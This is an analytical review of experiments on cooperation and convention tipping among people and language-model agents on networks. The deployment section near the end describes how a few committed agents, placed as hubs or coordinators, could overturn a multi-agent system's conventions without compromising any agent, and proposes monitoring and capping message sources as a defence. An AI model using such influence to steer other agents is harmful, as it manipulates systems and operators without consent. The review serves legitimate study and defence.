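Hubs have an advantage in these games, whatever they earn, because more people see their choices. In a large Barabási-Albert network, the best-connected quarter of the nodes hold half of all link ends, and the best-connected ninth hold a third. If the best-connected quarter prefer one colour, it can therefore make up half of what people see among their neighbours. Those who prefer the other colour have good reason to switch, since a smaller payment is better than none.

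In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority must be to change a convention when it has no hub advantage. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, who repeatedly met in pairs and earned money if both suggested the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began to insist on a new one. The old name survived when the planted participants made up less than a quarter of the group, but most of the others switched when the share was about a quarter or more.

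The tipping point can be below one half because people judge from a limited number of recent meetings. A person who meets partners at random does better to keep the old name until half of the group uses the new one, but a small sample can show a majority for the new name before then. Suppose people switch when more than half of their last twelve partners used the new name. If only the planted participants use it, a given person has about a 1.4% chance of seeing such a majority when the planted participants make up 25% of the group, and a 0.07% chance when they make up 15%. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will see a majority for the new name.

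The well-mixed prisoner's dilemma lacks this feedback, because switching to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by the same amount however many others cooperate. In a game with a payoff of 1 for a match, switching to the minority's choice loses 0.5 per meeting when 25% of partners use it, breaks even at 50% and gains 0.5 at 75%.

Committed minorities also affect residents' earnings in opposite ways in coordination games and social dilemmas. In a naming game, residents who meet a planted participant using a different name fail to match and lose money, so they have a reason to change. In a social dilemma, defectors who meet a committed cooperator collect the full benefit, so they have a reason to keep defecting. Suri and Watts use a similar argument to explain why influence can travel along a chain of neighbours in coordination games. If A changes and B no longer matches, B has a clear incentive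 to follow, which in turn gives C one. In a social dilemma, B can benefit from A's cooperation without changing.

The students in Aragón responded to their neighbours' actions and ignored their earnings, which removed the hubs' advantage. This behaviour is an obstacle only in the prisoner's dilemma, because in a matching game the neighbours' actions are all a player needs to know.

Comparing these experiments with the naming game does not isolate the effect of the incentives, because they also differ in other ways. Suri and Watts planted 17% of the players, which would have been too few even in the naming game, and nobody has planted 25% or more in a comparable prisoner's dilemma among people. But in the formula fitted to the students' behaviour, adding cooperators never makes cooperation sustain itself at a higher level, so a sudden tipping point in the prisoner's dilemma seems unlikely.

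## Language-model agents playing the prisoner's dilemma on networks

Researchers wrote the copying rules for the simulations, but they inferred people's rules from the moves people made in the laboratory. They have to study language-model agents the way they study people. A program describes the game and the latest results in text, and the model replies with a move. Nobody has specified how the model should respond to its neighbours, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a hub or a small minority can influence it.

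### Cooperative and calculating hubs

In Xuan Qiu's *NetworkGames*, 50 agents running on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small 2024 Meta model, played on a Barabási-Albert network with 96 links. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each agent chose a separate move for each neighbour, unlike the agents in most network models. The prompt included the agent's assigned personality, the payoffs, the agent's history with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

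The personalities were the 16 types in Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme for classifying people. In games between isolated pairs, the eight "feeling" types cooperated in 76% of moves and the eight "thinking" types in 22%.

Qiu then chose the personalities of the five best-connected agents, a tenth of the population, and assigned the other agents' personalities at random. The prompt for cooperative hubs mentioned valuing "harmony and cooperation", while the prompt for calculating hubs described a confident leader who pursues success and efficiency. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

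| Run | All personalities random | Cooperative hubs | Calculating hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second random seed | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third random seed | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

Cooperative hubs raised cooperation in every run, but the increase was 24 percentage points in the main run and only 6 with the third seed. Qiu's headline claim that hubs can double cooperation is based on comparing cooperative hubs with calculating ones. Compared with random personalities, cooperative hubs raised cooperation by about half in the main run. The effect also looks weaker with 300 agents. Qiu attributes this to the greater distances in a larger network, but results vary enough between seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

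### How much the hubs' own moves explain

Changing a hub's personality changes its moves on all its links, even if no other agent reacts. *NetworkGames* does not list the agents' degrees, but the best-connected tenth of a large Barabási-Albert network holds just under a third of all link ends. If the same share held in a network of 50 agents, roughly 50 of the 96 links would have a hub at one or both ends.

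The reported payoffs also imply that agents cooperated in about 64% of individual moves in the main run with random personalities. If the five hubs had cooperated in every move and everyone else had behaved as before, both agents would have cooperated on about 56% of links overall. That average combines about 64% of the links between a hub and an ordinary agent, all links between hubs, and 43.8% of the remaining links.

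The hubs' own moves can therefore explain at most about half of the rise from 43.8% to 67.5%. The rest must come from other agents cooperating more, though possibly only on their links with hubs. If cooperation on links without a hub had stayed the same, cooperation on 89% of the hubs' links would have been enough to reach 67.5%. Agents could see their partner's personality type, so part of their response may have been a reaction to the label. In a separate test, agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with "feeling" types.

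The calculating hubs' own moves could account for the drop in cooperation without any influence on other agents. If those hubs had always defected and nobody else had changed, overall cooperation would have fallen to about 21%, below the 28.0% that Qiu found. The hubs' own moves could also easily account for the smallest gain from cooperative hubs, which was 6 points.

Agents did respond to their neighbours in general, though. When Qiu removed the sentence about how many neighbours had cooperated, mutual cooperation fell from 42.0% to 23.4% on the scale-free network and to nearly the same level on the other networks. This is about what one would expect from separate pairs, since agents in isolated pairs cooperated in 49% of moves, and two such agents acting independently would both cooperate 24% of the time. Removing the history with the partner barely changed cooperation in pairs. These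 agents seem to follow the reported majority more than they reciprocate, which would give hubs influence because many neighbours see them, not because they earn more. But Qiu removed the neighbour information only in runs with random personalities, so the test does not show how much of the hub effect depended on it.

None of these runs is an invasion, because agents never change their personalities or copy one another's, so a cooperative personality cannot spread. Half of the personality types are also fairly cooperative from the start. A better test would place the five cooperative hubs among agents without any personality, which cooperated in only 7% of moves when playing in pairs. Placing the same five personalities on low-degree nodes would show whether position mattered, but Qiu did not try it.

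The other models Qiu tested, small versions of Qwen and Gemma, cooperated far less. On the scale-free network, the two linked agents both cooperated on 6% of links with Qwen and 18% with Gemma. Qiu reports hub results only for LLaMA.

### The Aragón experiment with language models

In an early test, language models did not react to a fixed network as people do. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the ring experiment of Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did.

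Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the Aragón student experiment with newer models, on the same two networks and with the same payoffs. They tested nine models whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families, released between 2023 and 2025. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown", which made it less likely that a model would recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training.

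Cooperation differed widely between the nine models on the grid. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the students'. That choice partly explains why the model's overall level of cooperation is similar to theirs. The comparison between networks is more informative, because the researchers chose the model using only the grid results.

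| | Grid, students | Grid, Llama 4 | Network with degrees 2 to 16, students | Network with degrees 2 to 16, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation) | 17.0 points | 6.9 points | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Average cooperation, new neighbours every round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 32.2% | 36.1% |

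With fixed neighbours, the model, like the students, cooperated at nearly the same rate on both networks, so hubs gave cooperation no noticeable advantage. As in the original experiment, agents could not see that a hub had earned more in total.

Agents on the grid differed in how often they cooperated only slightly more than chance would predict. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 6.9 percentage points, compared with the 6.4 expected if every agent had cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1% in each of 51 rounds. The agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, and they lacked the students' mix of habitual cooperators and habitual defectors even when the model's randomness setting varied between agents. On the other network, where agents had different numbers of neighbours, the spread was close to the students'.

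The model's average also came from different behaviour than the students'. After cooperating on the grid, agents cooperated again at rates that differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, agents were more likely to cooperate when their neighbours were cooperative, while students were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random narrowed some of these gaps but did not close them.

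Similar average cooperation among the agents and the students is therefore poor evidence about what a planted minority would do. Defecting agents seem more likely than the students were to switch to cooperation in a cooperative neighbourhood, so well-placed cooperators might influence them more, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not plant any.

### Strategies that spread when they earn more

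Testing whether a strategy can invade requires agents that can adopt more successful strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a way to study this with little compute. They asked a language model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and then turned the strategies into code. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated in the first round and broadly followed Tit for Tat afterwards.

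Twelve agents, each with one of the attitudes, played 1,000 rounds against each of the others. Agents then replaced one another as in the Moran process, the finite-population model of Nowak and colleagues, until only one attitude was left.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 runs for each setting. In the setting closest to an invasion, eight agents were aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. If payoffs had no influence, one of the two milder attitudes would take over in 33% of runs. The table gives the actual share.

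| Model that wrote the strategies | Direct request | Game disguised as a real situation | Strategy revised after self-criticism | Range when 10% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 68% | 41% | 36–40% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78% | 54% | 72% | 34–48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 35% | 44% | 23–39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 40% | 38% | 30–37% |

Without errors, the minority did better than chance in all twelve combinations. The older models in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues did worse with a direct request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64% and ChatGPT-4o reached 34%, about the same as chance.

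GPT-5.4 Mini with a direct request comes closest to a population of defectors, since its aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in fewer than 1% of moves. These strategies earned 1.02 per round against each other, while a cooperative strategy earned 1.07 against them and 3.00 against its own kind. Even a lone cooperative agent therefore earns more than the aggressive agents around it. In matches of 1,000 rounds, being exploited in the first round barely lowers its average payoff.

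With these payoffs, Nowak and colleagues' formula gives four reciprocators an 80% chance of taking over, if neutral strategies count as cooperative. The simulations gave 78%. For a single reciprocator, the formula gives 24%, compared with 8% if payoffs had no influence. Zúñiga Bolívar did not simulate a single invader, but the close match for four reciprocators makes 24% a reasonable estimate.

Other strategies do face a threshold. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for the disguised game, cooperative ones earned 0.99 against aggressive ones, while aggressive ones earned 1.29 against each other. With these payoffs, cooperative strategies need to make up about 28% of a large population before they earn more than aggressive ones.

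Populations can still cooperate when aggressive strategies win, though. After self-criticism, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round when playing each other, which is possible only if they cooperate most of the time. They won 59% of runs, and those runs therefore ended in fairly cooperative populations.

Errors did more damage to the invaders. If two Tit for Tat players each make the wrong move 10% of the time, each mistake sets off retaliation, so in the long run they cooperate only half the time and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. Errors lowered the minority's success rate to between 23% and 48%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

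Models can discriminate less between partners when they choose each move than when they write a strategy. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models chose every move in tournaments against classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited partners that cooperated freely. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile populations, as theory predicts for unconditional cooperators.

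### When new strategies come from a language model

In the Moran process that Willis and colleagues used, agents can only inherit an existing attitude. If a language model rewrites the strategies in each generation, cooperation can change even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem with a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, whose agents played a donor game for ten generations. The better-earning half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The study had no control in which survival was random, so the rise with Claude could come from the model writing more generous strategies each time.

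*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* combined evolving strategies with networks. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma using strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these strategies replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. This is a weaker result than showing that cooperation can invade a population of defectors, and it comes from a 2024 model.

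In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi-K2 agents played games in which they could read each other's programs, each with instructions to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise its payoff. In the Coin Game, a social dilemma in which players collect coins on a grid, the payoff maximisers tended to take over from almost any starting mixture. Cooperative agents therefore had little chance of growing from a minority, even though reading programs might be expected to help them find each other, much like the secret handshake.

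### From pairs to groups

In a two-player game, a Tit for Tat player can stop cooperating with a defector, but in a group game, a player can punish one defector only by withholding from everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. Users met in random groups and tended to copy the settings of others who earned more. In the public goods game, each group's contributions were doubled and split equally among its members.

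| Public goods game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective setting at the end | 40% | 11% |
| Welfare, from 0% (nobody contributes) to 100% (everyone does) | 65% | 4% |

A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, and such groups earn far more than others. If half of the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, but practically no groups of 64 are. The runs suggest that a small cooperative minority would struggle in large groups, although they did not start from one.

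*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these contests: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. Companies would plausibly run these models in large numbers, but they are not the strongest available in late 2026. In the game, six players with 40 units each could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their savings with some probability. When that probability is above one half, splitting the target equally is an equilibrium, so cooperating is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma.

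Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in mixed groups and calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy higher earners, so that rare newcomers could take over. In a population of six agents, Qwen3-235B did best. It often contributed nothing in the last round, and within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more. In a population of 30 agents that met in random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk, contributing almost exactly its fair share of 20 units. The winner had already changed by the time the population reached seven or eight agents. When there is more than one group, agents that ruin their own group's chances can earn less than agents in other groups.

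Grok 4.20 behaved much like a committed cooperator. It contributed 37 of its 40 units on average, even when there was no risk and contributing could help nobody. Most of the other models took advantage of it. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units at positive risk, but only 10.5 when all five of its partners were Grok agents.

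## Overturning an established convention among language-model agents

Agents that work together also have to agree on matters where neither side gives anything up, such as what to call a shared file or which of two message formats to use. Any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one. Once a population has settled on a choice, a minority that prefers another has to get the majority to switch, and the majority's only benefit from the existing choice is that everyone agrees on it.

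Researchers study this situation with the naming game. Two agents meet, each picks a word from a short list without seeing the other's pick, and both gain if the words match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave each agent 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. Each language-model agent's prompt showed its last few meetings, usually five, and did not mention a larger population.

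As in laboratory matching games with people, an agent scores more by switching to a new word once more than half of its partners use it, and a stubborn minority lowers residents' scores instead of raising them. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten committed leaves could not convert the defecting hub of a star, because the hub scored highly by defecting against them. In the naming game, the same ten leaves would convert the hub, because it would fail to match them at every meeting until it switched.

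### From one agent in 48 to two in three

Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one of two letters, Q or M, and then made some agents always use the other letter. The critical mass was the smallest number of these committed agents that got everyone else to switch, within 30 rounds for most models. A round has as many meetings as there are agents.

| Model | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
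|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The range from 2% to 67% therefore depends on the letter as much as on the model. The favoured letter is the one populations tended to settle on when they started without any history. Individual agents showed no significant preference on their first pick, yet Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs. The bias comes from how the models respond to mixed histories. After two particular mismatches in a row, Llama 3.1 chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

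The 25% that tipped groups of people in the laboratory lies well inside this range. Here too, short memories can bring the critical mass below one half. Suppose that each ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If partners use the new word with probability x, the chance that at least three of the five did is

B(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

If a share p of the agents is committed to always picking the new word, the word's share of all picks, x, settles where x = p + (1 − p)B(x). Here B(x) is the probability that an uncommitted agent picks the new word when its share is x. At p = 10%, x stalls at about 11%, so almost no uncommitted agents have switched. Above p = 16.5%, the only solution is full adoption, and the new word takes over.

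Language models play roughly like this. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents fitted a rule of matching their partners' recent picks. The models in the table vary around 16.5% because they also favour particular letters.

### Ten thousand agents on a network

Querying a language model for every choice in a large population would cost too much, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the agents with a lookup table. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, including the shorter ones at the start of a run. They gave the model each history and recorded in the table the probability it assigned to each word. The simulations closely matched runs with live models.

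Chance affects the outcome less in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population plotted to 100% in the largest.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed these tables on networks. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as she/he and tall/short. In each step, the program picked a random link, and the two agents it connected played.

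Two of the networks were wired at random, with power-law degree distributions. With an exponent of 2.5, agents had from 4 to 100 links and averaged 8.6. With an exponent of 5, most agents had four or five links. Passaro and colleagues filled the memories of all 10,000 agents with one word, except for a committed share that always used the other. They placed the committed agents on the nodes with the most links, on the nodes with the fewest, or at random. The critical mass was the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

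| Network | Committed agents on hubs | On random nodes | On low-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal degrees (exponent 2.5) | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly equal degrees (exponent 5) | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, overturning the convention takes about 260 committed agents placed on hubs, 1,600 placed at random or 3,490 placed on low-degree nodes. These figures are medians over the four models, the eleven pairs and both directions of change. Placement on hubs never required more committed agents than random placement, and random placement never required more than placement on low-degree nodes.

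### How much of the advantage is exposure

The three figures for the unequal network correspond to nearly the same amount of contact. The best-connected 2.6% of its agents, a random 16%, and the least-connected 34.9% each hold about 16% of all link ends. On the nearly equal network, each of the three groups holds about 13%.

This is because an agent with 40 links plays ten times as often as an agent with four. If the links were constantly reshuffled, the chance of an ordinary agent meeting a committed one would equal the committed agents' share of link ends, whatever the ordinary agent's own degree. The calculation for majorities of five would still hold with that share in place of p. Where the committed agents sit in the network would change only how many of them are needed to reach the required share.

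The copying model without payoffs also predicts influence in proportion to links. This effect is far weaker than the hub advantage that Vilone and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma.

The medians match well, but single cases match less closely. For QwQ and the pair wife/husband, in the direction that was easier to overturn, the critical masses of 7%, 22% and 39% correspond to about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends, so hubs were less effective per link than ordinary nodes in that case. The hubs' advantage also depends on how agents meet. On the unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have 55 links on average and the least-connected half have 4.4, so the best-connected agents play 12.6 times as often. If every agent instead started the same number of conversations, each with a random neighbour, the ratio would fall to about five.

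In Passaro and colleagues' runs where a convention formed from scratch, hubs reached a given success rate before low-degree nodes in 109 of 115 comparisons. But low-degree nodes needed only 1.5 times as many rounds in the median case, even though hubs played 12.6 times as often per round. Much of a hub's extra experience does little for it because an agent cannot reliably match its partners while they still disagree among themselves.

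As a control, they redrew every link before each meeting while keeping each agent's degree the same. At a success rate of 80%, the hubs' lead hardly changed, so hubs led because they played more often, and lasting neighbours were not required. At 60%, reshuffling delayed low-degree nodes by 15% and hubs by only 4%, because an agent with four fixed partners can agree with them early. These local agreements later slow consensus across the network. Without fixed neighbours, the median time to consensus fell by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. The reshuffled runs covered only how conventions form, so the link-end arithmetic is better evidence that exposure also explains the results for committed minorities.

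### Word pairs, and where Llama differs

The critical mass depends heavily on which word the residents use. In most pairs, overturning the word that well-mixed populations favour takes more committed agents than overturning the other. QwQ is the most extreme case. For the pair gay/straight, one convention survived until committed agents, placed on hubs, made up 97.7% of the population, while the reverse change needed 0.1%. Three of QwQ's eleven pairs behaved like this in one direction. A critical mass this high means that the model will hardly use one of the words, and no placement of committed agents could make an attack on the convention practical.

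The threshold also depends on the network when committed agents are placed at random. The table compares a network where everyone has four links with a well-mixed population, again using medians over word pairs.

| Model | Favoured word, four links each | Favoured word, well-mixed | Other word, four links each | Other word, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
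| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The network is clearly easier to tip for GPT-4o and Phi-4 in both directions, and for QwQ in one. A test in a well-mixed population would therefore overstate how robust these conventions are, by more than a factor of two for Phi-4.

Llama shows the opposite pattern for its favoured words, which are harder to overturn on the sparse network. Agreement on its other words is so fragile that the placement of committed agents barely matters. In six of nine pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn it. In two others, her/his and short/tall, agreement on "her" or "short" collapsed without any committed agents.

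The Llama results also show that fixed neighbours sometimes do more than expose agents to one another. Large well-mixed Llama populations never agreed on young/old, but every run reached agreement on the two sparsest networks. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links, no run did. In a few cases the network determines which word wins. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when well-mixed, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs when every agent had four links. The same word won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

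### Exchanging beliefs instead of words

In the same month, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different task. The agents ran on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent held a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, in a claim such as "Humans use only 10 percent of their brains", and revised it after learning another participant's estimate.

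Dhayalkar measured these revisions for 49 combinations of own and peer credence, 45 claims and four wordings of the peer's message, for a total of 73,080 measurements including control runs. Dhayalkar then fitted a function to the measurements and used it in place of the models in simulations of 10,000 agents. In each of 30 rounds, every agent consulted one random neighbour. The simulations used 27 networks, including Barabási-Albert ones. Up to 10% of the agents were stubborn, with a credence fixed at 0.95.

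Neither the network's average degree nor its algebraic connectivity (which is higher when a network is harder to cut into separate parts) uniquely explained any of the variation in the final average credence. In smaller runs with twelve live agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, compared with up to 0.82 for changing the model.

Stubborn agents also had little effect on the average, which moved by at most 0.15 as their share rose to 10%. But the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 10% for Mistral 7B.

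Dhayalkar attributes the outcomes to drift within the models. An exchange between two agents tends to shift their average credence up or down, and these small shifts add up over many rounds. For four of the eight models, most populations ended up confident in false claims. When two agents' credences differed by at least 0.3, between 5% and 24% of revisions moved away from the peer's estimate, which could not happen if agents were taking a weighted average of the two credences.

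### How both results can hold

The two studies disagree less about hubs than their titles suggest. Dhayalkar does not report where the stubborn agents were in the network or compare hubs with low-degree nodes. If the program placed them at random, 10% of the agents had about 10% of the link ends. That is below the 16% median for random placement on Passaro and colleagues' unequal network, so more than half of the conventions there would have survived the same attack. Dhayalkar did vary average degree and connectivity, but these describe a network as a whole, while the largest effect in the naming game came from positions within one network.

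The consensus measure also makes stubborn agents look more disruptive than they are. Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus if the standard deviation of the credences was below 0.12. If that figure includes the stubborn agents, and 10% of the population holds 0.95 while everyone else holds the same lower credence v, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − v). It exceeds 0.12 whenever v is below 0.55, so the run would not count as consensus even though the ordinary agents agree completely. This fits the finding that consensus fell least for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, whose populations tended to end with high credences. The measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama populations also lost consensus on a true claim that they mostly believed.

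The same arithmetic makes the shift in the average less impressive. Replacing a tenth of a population that averages 0.2 with agents at 0.95 raises the average by 0.075, even if no other agent changes.

The difference in task probably matters most. In the naming game, a word is right only because others use it, so each agent that switches gives the others more reason to switch. Dhayalkar's prompt instead asked for calibrated estimates of claims about brains, which are true or false whatever the neighbours think, and it offered no reward for matching.

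De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, show how these two situations can be extremes of one model. Fifty agents chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first one closely followed

½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own preference. If β exceeds 1 and h is small, the population can rest in agreement on either opinion, and a committed minority can tip it from one to the other. With no preference at all, the formula puts the critical mass at about 3% of everyone for β = 1.2 and 24% for β = 3. The change then outlasts the minority's departure.

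If the agents' preference is strong, the population can settle in only one state. De Marzo and colleagues added 225 stubborn agents that favoured non-renewable energy to 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B. Once the stubborn agents left, the population returned to renewable energy. Dhayalkar's agents seem closer to this case because their drift is strong.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that average their neighbours' opinions. When ordinary agents keep giving some weight to their own original view, a stubborn hub no longer brings the whole network to its opinion, and the outcome is a weighted compromise. Suppose that in each round an agent moves halfway towards a random peer's credence and a fifth of the way back towards its own original view of 0.3. If 10% of peers are stuck at 0.95, the agent settles at 0.43. This shift of 0.13 is about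 the size that Dhayalkar found, and it grows smoothly with the number of stubborn agents, without a tipping point.

The studies also differ in run length, though this explains less. Passaro and colleagues ran simulations for up to 100,000 rounds, compared with Dhayalkar's 30. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) found that a committed minority moving around a network of rule-following agents nearly always wins eventually, so a short run can make a convention look more stable than it is. But 30 rounds were enough to tip most of Ashery and colleagues' small populations, and more time would not help a minority whose effect has already levelled off.

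### Influence in deployed systems

The naming-game results apply most directly to choices where agents benefit from matching each other, such as file names, data formats or which of two equivalent tools a group uses. A few ordinary agents that never change their choice can be enough to overturn such a convention if many other agents interact with them, so an attacker does not need to break into any agent or hide instructions in its messages.

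Hub-and-spoke systems, in which a coordinator hands out work, are the extreme case. Each worker deals only with the coordinator, so under the majority-of-five rule, three meetings with a committed coordinator are enough to convert any worker, however many workers there are. This follows from Passaro and colleagues' reasoning about exposure, though they did not simulate a star network.

De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority that posts more than others can have influence out of proportion to its size, because agents respond to the opinions they see. Monitoring what agents see is therefore more useful than counting suspicious agents. An operator could log the share of each agent's incoming messages that comes from each source and cap that share, which would remove much of a hub's advantage.

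For questions of fact, Dhayalkar's results suggest choosing the model and the wording of messages before considering how the agents are connected. Changing only how agents phrased their estimates raised the final average credence of Qwen 2.5 3B populations from 0.30 to 0.61. Dhayalkar recommends measuring a model's drift on claims known to be false, in pairs of agents, before using it in a group. Agreement among many copies of a model whose credence drifts upward is no evidence that a claim is true.

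Both large simulations leave out much of what live agents could do. An agent in the extracted tables knows only which words its last five meetings produced. It cannot recognise a partner that never changes, ask for a reason or warn others. A live committed agent could also argue for its choice. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), models classified texts and often abandoned their answers after seeing a dissenting one with an explanation.

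Laustsen and colleagues also paired different models, whereas each population in the two large simulations used only one. Across seven models, the outcome depended more on the listening model than on the speaking one. In about 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the listener became more certain of its original answer. A hub's influence in a mixed population would therefore depend on which models its neighbours run, and a few resistant models on well-connected nodes might be as effective at protecting a convention as committed agents are at attacking it.

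Memory and vocabulary could also matter. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran networks of 16 live agents, which had ten letters to choose from. Centralised networks kept more competing conventions in use than decentralised ones. With a longer memory, agents settled more slowly on decentralised networks and faster on centralised ones, where they often settled into lasting disagreement. Every agent had three links, so these runs did not test the effect of hubs.

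The models tested are also old or small. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Dhayalkar's largest model has 9 billion parameters. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely, which could make newer agents better at agreeing but also easier to lock into a choice someone else made. Running Dhayalkar's belief exchange on a current model, with stubborn agents placed first on hubs and then on low-degree nodes, would test whether position matters when the question has a correct answer.
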